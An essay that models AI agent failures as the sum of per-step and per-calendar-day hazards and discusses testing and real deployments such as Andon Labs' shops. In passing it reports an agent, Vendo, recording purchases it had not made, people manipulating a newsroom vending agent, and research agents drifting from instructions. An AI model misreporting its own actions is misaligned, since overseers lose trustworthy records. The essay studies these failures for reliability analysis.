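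Late deliveries are harder to classify because the supplier causes the delay, but each order carries a risk of delay, as in Vending-Bench. Without a count of orders, a rate per calendar day suits late deliveries only if the agent orders at a steady pace.

If a is the hazard per step from activity and b is the hazard per day from the calendar, the simplest model adds the two, as for the earlier agent with expiring logins:

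cumulative hazard = a × steps + b × days

Singpurwalla and Wilson (1998), in *Failure models indexed by two scales*, use an additive hazards model to connect time and usage. One of their examples is a product under warranty, which fails on a certain date and after a certain amount of use. They treat usage as a random process instead of a fixed schedule, so their model allows for uncertainty about future workload.

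If the log records the kind of each failure, a is the number of activity failures divided by total steps, and b is the number of calendar failures divided by total days. Without that record, a researcher can estimate both by comparing two groups of agents that work at different paces. Suppose agents that take 300 steps a day fail 0.167 times a day, and agents that take 30 steps fail 0.032 times. The difference of 0.135 failures a day comes from 270 extra steps, so a is 0.0005 per step. Subtracting a times the daily steps from either group's rate leaves about 0.017 per day for b.

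The model assumes that the two kinds of failure don't interact, but an agent that returns to work after an idle week may rely on outdated notes, which would make its next steps more likely to fail than usual. Comparing the failure rate per step just after long pauses with the rate at other times would show whether this happens.

### Musa's execution time

Software engineers faced a similar choice in the 1970s. According to *Software Reliability Theory* (Lyu, 2002), models of software failure used only calendar time until 1975, and the best formula varied from project to project. *A theory of software reliability and its application* (Musa, 1975) instead measured failures in *execution time*, the time a processor spends running the program. A separate calculation then converted execution time into calendar time so managers could plan a schedule.

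The reasoning, as Musa and Ackerman (1989) put it in *Quantifying Software Validation*, is that "a piece of software that is never executed never fails." Lyu reports substantial evidence that execution time works better than calendar time in models of software that improves as engineers fix it. Removing the effect of varying use simplified the models and improved their predictions.

Steps are a reasonable equivalent of execution time for agents. Execution time depends on processor speed, and Musa and Ackerman suggest estimating it in large systems by counting commands or transactions. Lyu also accepts transactions as a substitute when execution time isn't available.

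However, Musa's calendar component only converts execution time into dates. It doesn't add failures, so b is zero in the notation above. This is reasonable for a program that stays the same in a stable environment, such as the permanently installed terminal software in Musa and Ackerman's example. An agent that depends on other companies' websites and on instructions from people needs the extra term.

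### A forecast for 14 days

Suppose an agent averages one activity failure per 2,000 steps and one calendar failure per 60 days. Over 14 days, calendar failures add 14/60, or about 0.23, to the cumulative hazard, however many steps the agent takes.

| Steps per day | Activity part | Calendar part | 14-day survival | Survival without the calendar part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 2.10 | 0.23 | 10% | 12% |
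| 30 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 64% | 81% |

Leaving out calendar failures makes little difference for the busy agent, but it nearly halves the quiet agent's estimated chance of failing, from 36% to 19%. Per-step failures and calendar failures contribute equally at about 33 steps a day. Below that pace, improving the agent's accuracy per step helps less than protecting it from outside changes.

These figures treat the first failure as the end of the run. In many jobs, somebody repairs the damage and the agent carries on. If the hazards stay the same after each repair, the cumulative hazard is also the expected number of failures, which over 14 days is 2.3 for the busy agent and 0.44 for the quiet one. A manager can use these numbers to plan staff time for repairs.

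Some calendar failures have known dates, so a constant b describes them badly. A login that expires on day 10 poses no risk before then. If the agent has a 10% chance of failing to renew it, the forecast should multiply the survival probability by 0.9 from day 10 onwards and leave this login out of b.

### Why a ten-hour test can't measure the calendar rate

In a ten-hour test at 20 seconds per step, the example agent takes 1,800 steps, as many as in six days of work at 300 steps a day, but only 0.42 days elapse. The test should produce an average of 0.9 activity failures and 0.007 calendar failures.

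Repeating the test helps estimate only the activity failure rate, a. If a company accumulates 500 hours of testing, restarting the agent after every failure, it can expect about 45 activity failures, enough to estimate a to within a factor of about 1.3. But 500 hours is only 21 days, and the company has a 71% chance of seeing no calendar failures in that time. That result would be consistent with a calendar failure rate anywhere from zero to about one a week, so the 14-day forecast for the quiet deployment could be anywhere from 11% to 81%.

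A simulation by Duchesne shows a more extreme form of the problem. It generated 100 lifetimes from a model of car parts in which mileage had far more influence than age. In a typical sample, the estimated effect of age was tens of thousands of times too small. The estimated survival probabilities were still close to the truth for cars in ordinary use (for example, 56% when the true value was 55%), but the fitted model would predict almost no failures for a car that hardly moves. Similarly, a test in which agents work without a break can give good forecasts for busy deployments but poor ones for deployments that are mostly idle.

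Measuring b directly is slow because the company would need about 1,200 agent-days to see 20 calendar failures. It could run 40 agents for 30 days, but if they all used the same website, one redesign could stop them all at once. Those 40 failures would share a single outside cause and wouldn't be independent, so the agents should work with different services and accounts.

A quicker method is to split b into two parts:

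b = outside changes per day × chance that a change causes a failure

Engineers can count the changes in the company's own records, such as past password expiries and interface updates. They can estimate the chance of failure with a short test in which they cause these changes on purpose. If a relevant change happens every six days and the agent mishandles 10 of 100 staged changes, b is 1/6 × 0.10, or one failure per 60 days. The 10% figure is uncertain (roughly 5% to 18%), so the quiet deployment's probability of surviving 14 days is between 53% and 72%, if the activity rate and the frequency of changes are known. This range is much narrower than the one from 500 hours of ordinary testing, but it leaves out changes that nobody thought to stage.

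### Usage needs a forecast too

The forecasts so far assumed a known pace of work. Suppose instead that half of a company's deployments take 100 steps a day and half take 500. Using their average pace of 300 steps a day gives a 12% chance of avoiding an activity failure for 14 days. But the slower half have a 50% chance and the faster half have a 3% chance, so the correct average is 26%. Including calendar failures lowers it to 21%.

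The average pace gives too low a figure because survival falls steeply at first and then levels off. Going from 300 to 100 steps a day raises survival by 37 percentage points, while going from 300 to 500 lowers it by at most 12. The forecast should therefore average the survival probabilities of the different workloads, not the workloads themselves. Duchesne's general rule is to calculate survival for each possible usage history and average the results, weighted by the probability of each history. The additive model is collapsible, so the company needs only the distribution of total steps by day 14.

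Lasting differences between deployments affect the forecast much more than daily fluctuations do. If every deployment had a random mixture of 100-step and 500-step days, the busy and quiet days would mostly even out over two weeks. The chance of avoiding an activity failure would be 13%, almost the same as at a steady 300 steps per day. Two companies with the same average number of steps per day can therefore have very different forecasts if one company's deployments have lasting differences and the other's only vary from day to day.

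Singpurwalla and Wilson model usage with several random processes, including the Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate. The Poisson process might suit an agent that answers unrelated customer requests. For more complicated workloads, a researcher can use computer simulation, as Singpurwalla and Wilson do, to generate thousands of possible usage histories and average the survival probabilities.

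Past usage may be a poor guide to how many days a given amount of processor time will take. In Musa and Ackerman's worked example, a program had run for 11 processor hours during 73 days of testing, and their model predicted that it would need another 4.9 to reach its reliability target. At the earlier average pace, this would have taken about 33 days. Their calendar calculation, which accounted for the project's staff and equipment, predicted 3.3 days.

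After a week without failure, the company knows how many steps the agent takes a day and can improve its forecast. With calendar failures included, an agent that takes 100 steps a day has a 63% chance of surviving another week, and one that takes 500 has a 15% chance. Nearly all of the agents still working after two weeks will be those that take fewer steps, so the fleet's failure rate falls, as it does with tasks of mixed difficulty.

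### When compressed testing is valid

Manufacturers often can't wait for a product to fail in normal use. *A Review of Accelerated Test Models* (Escobar and Meeker, 2006) gives the example of a washing-machine bearing with a median life of 12 years at eight loads a week. At 112 loads a week, the median falls to about ten months, assuming the faster pace doesn't change how many loads the bearing can survive.

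The equivalent for an agent is to remove the waiting time between steps. If each step takes 20 seconds, fourteen days of work at 300 steps a day can run in about 23 hours. The agent reads the same text and takes the same actions, so removing the pauses should do little harm if nothing relevant would have changed during them.

Squeezing a month of orders into an afternoon could make an agent look less reliable than it would be in normal use, because the hazard per request may rise with the number of open requests. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a test of Vendo, an Andon Labs agent that was supposed to buy supplies for a Fortune conference. About 25 editors and reporters sent it requests and tried to make it fail. With dozens of requests at once, Vendo lost track of several orders and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It ordered everything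 the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune that the agent does well with a single task but gets "a bit overwhelmed" by a hundred in parallel. This is limited evidence, since it comes from a single demonstration.

A researcher can check whether pace matters by running the same tasks at several paces. If the number of steps before failure changes, the forecast needs a model of how pace affects lifetime. *Accelerated life tests at higher usage rates* (Yang, 2005) includes such an effect for products whose lives are measured in miles or cycles. Any model still has to extrapolate to paces slower than those tested, and Escobar and Meeker warn that a formula can fit test data very well and give nonsense outside the range of those data.

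The test also needs the same mix of work as the deployment. Musa and Ackerman call this mix the *operational profile*, the possible inputs and how often each occurs. Testers often skip repetitive cases to find faults sooner, which raises the failure rate. In Musa and Ackerman's example, this doubled the rate, so they halved the measured rate to predict normal operation. Musa's *Software Reliability Modeling* notes that the only practical way to estimate this correction was from a similar project. Without the correction, engineers could still track relative progress but couldn't trust the absolute failure rate. Likewise, a compressed test can be good enough to compare two agents but still give a poor forecast for either.

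Failures that depend on calendar time add another difficulty. Duchesne gives the example of a device whose age is its time in weeks plus five times its total use. One week of intensive testing ages it as much as 14.6 weeks of normal use. If the formula is right, the device is equally likely to survive either period, but calendar time accounts for only 2% of its age in the test, compared with 29% in normal use. Forecasting from the test therefore requires already knowing how much a calendar week counts relative to use.

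For the example agent, one day of elapsed time adds as much failure risk as 33 steps. The agent has about the same chance, 64%, of surviving five hours of continuous testing as 14 days of deployment at 30 steps a day. But activity causes 99% of the failures in the test, while elapsed time causes slightly more than half of those in deployment, so fixing only the problems found in the test will miss most of the later failures.

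A simulated calendar can reveal some of the failures that occur over weeks of operation. *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays weeks of real news, market data and social media posts. The agent decides when to act, and the simulation jumps ahead whenever the agent waits. In two tasks that required a web browser, agents that set their own sleep times sometimes went whole days without doing meaningful work. They did much better with scheduled wake-ups. A ten-hour test of continuous activity would not reveal this problem. The simulation leaves out the model's response time, which is reasonable for agents that act rarely over several weeks but not for agents that must respond within seconds.

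Escobar and Meeker distinguish tests that estimate lifetimes from tests that apply unusual stress to expose weaknesses, and they consider it very risky to predict normal use from the second kind. In one case they cite, engineers spent heavily to remove a fault that would never have occurred outside the test. Fortune's attempt to break Vendo was a test of the second kind. So was an earlier experiment in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where people quickly manipulated an agent that ran a vending machine, according to Retail Customer Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026). An agent could have a much lower failure rate in an office where few people try to trick it.

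### Why short runs can't replace long ones

Twenty failure-free runs of 1,000 steps each total 20,000 steps. They are strong evidence about the first 1,000 steps of a run, but none of them went further. Estimating the hazard at step 4,000 from them requires an assumption about how the hazard changes after step 1,000.

With 20 clean runs, the cumulative hazard at step 1,000 is probably no higher than 3/20, or 0.15, so at least 86% of runs should survive that far. The table extends this limit to step 4,000 using Weibull curves of different shapes.

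| Assumed hazard after the start | Highest cumulative hazard at step 4,000 | Lowest survival probability |
|---|---|---|
| Falling (k = ½) | 0.30 | 74% |
| Constant (k = 1) | 0.60 | 55% |
| Rising (k = 2) | 2.40 | 9% |

Even the 9% figure assumes that the hazard rises smoothly. If the agent's notes become too long for its memory at step 2,000 and every run then fails, all 20 short runs would still show no failures. The choice of curve strongly affects estimates of 99% time horizons for the same reason.

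Five clean runs of 4,000 steps use the same 20,000 steps and avoid this problem, but they cover fewer different situations than 20 runs would. Their upper limit for the cumulative hazard at step 4,000 is 3/5, which gives a survival probability of at least 55% whether the hazard rises or falls.

Long runs can also differ in lasting ways. Jin and colleagues found more variation between repeated runs of the same model with the same scheduling method than from any other factor they compared, including the choice of model. Some of this variation was chance in individual decisions, but in some runs the agent had a persistent problem, such as repeatedly sleeping too long or forgetting the instructions. Estimating how common such runs are requires several independent runs, each long enough for the problem to appear, rather than more days within one run.

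A company can instead change the deployment to match the test. If it replaces the agent with a fresh copy every 1,000 steps, and nothing carries over, reaching step 4,000 means surviving four short runs. The 20 clean runs then support a survival probability of at least 0.86⁴, or 55%, without any assumption about what happens after step 1,000 of a single run. Something usually does carry over, so the test should start some copies with realistic state left over from earlier work.

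### The record of real deployments

Real deployments have now run long enough to test some of these ideas, but published accounts rarely include the numbers needed for a forecast. Several of the best-known examples come from Andon Labs, which moved from simulated vending machines to real businesses.

Lichtenberg reports that an agent had run a vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office for roughly a year by June 2026. Petersson said that after six months it was doing so well that it had become boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. These are the company's own claims. Lichtenberg does not say how many steps, sales, restarts or human corrections there were.

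In April 2026, Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, an agent named Luna received $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Within two weeks, it had hired employees but made mistakes with their schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. The excess stock included candles, according to Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026). *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's voice from day 13, describes suppliers who stop replying and tools that don't work.

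A café in Stockholm had similar problems with an agent called Mona. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs in its first week of buying stock, although the café had no stove. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a separate shelf.

The table compares these cases with the translation of Bun, which was a long coding project rather than a business.

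| Deployment | Period described | Activity | Human involvement | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office vending machine | About a year | Ran the business; no counts | Intended to run without human input | No count |
| Andon Market | First two weeks | Hiring, ordering, scheduling | Two full-time shop workers | Scheduling errors, excess stock |
| Stockholm café | Mainly the first week of orders | Ordering for a café | Baristas corrected the agent | Unusable or unsuitable food |
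| Bun translation | 11 days | 6,502 commits by up to 64 agents at once | Sumner watched and changed the workflows | 19 regressions, several machine crashes |

Most of the shop and café errors were activity failures. A bad order comes from a decision, and an agent that orders twice as often has twice as many chances to order badly. A supplier's failure to reply is an outside cause, though the number of unanswered messages also depends on how many the agent sends. None of these examples gives enough information to estimate a and b separately.

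The shop and café accounts also concentrate on the opening weeks, when reporters were most interested. Early errors in the new businesses and a quiet year for the vending machine are weak evidence that agents become more reliable with time. A vending machine is a simpler business than a café, as Petersson acknowledges, and he had a commercial reason to emphasize its success. To show a falling hazard, Andon Labs would need to publish every failure at one business since it opened, along with the amount of work done in each period.

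Most of these errors also didn't end the run. The café stayed open after the eggs arrived because people noticed the mistake. For such a business, the expected number and cost of failures are more useful than the chance of having none. At one calendar failure per 60 days, the business would have about 18 over a three-year lease, plus any activity failures, so it would need a reliable way to recover.

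*Wink* (2026) tested a system that intervenes when it detects that a coding agent is misbehaving. Across 10,554 runs with at least one intervention, agents recovered in 90.93% of those with a single intervention and 79.07% of those with several. If the example agent could recover from 91% of its activity failures, its chance of running for 14 days at 300 steps a day without an unrecovered activity failure would rise from 12% to 83%. Calendar failures would then be the larger risk. This calculation is optimistic because the system can only act on misbehavior it detects. The lower recovery rate in runs with several interventions also suggests that some runs are persistently harder to recover.

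Agents can also keep working after they have failed at the main task. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two projects in which agents debugged code and ran large experiments without human help, but didn't produce research up to the standard of a leading conference. The logs showed that the agents judged feedback poorly, lacked new ideas when the original ones failed, couldn't abandon bad approaches, had poor awareness of context and gradually drifted from their instructions. These are failures in how the agents worked, and none would appear in a record of crashes. A forecast based only on whether the agents were still running would have counted both projects as successes.

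Incident databases include many more cases but don't show how long agents ran in total. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 documented incidents from two public repositories and identified 12 kinds of failure. All 12 occurred both when people were closely involved and when agents worked with little oversight. These findings help a company decide what to test, but they don't show how often agents fail. The rate would be about 0.0007 incidents per agent-day if the incidents came from one million agent-days, and a hundred times lower if they came from 100 million. The repositories also can't include failures that nobody noticed or reported.

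To fill the same gap in ordinary software, Musa and Ackerman suggested building a usage meter into each product to count commands or transactions. Customers would report the reading periodically and whenever the software failed, and suppliers would encourage them to report minor failures too. An agent's scaffold could automatically count steps, days, restarts and human corrections. If a shop's meter recorded 40,000 steps in a year, with seven activity failures and five calendar failures, the estimated rates would be one activity failure per 5,700 steps or so and one calendar failure per 73 days. With so few failures, both estimates would be rough, but they would be enough to make a forecast for a busier or quieter shop.
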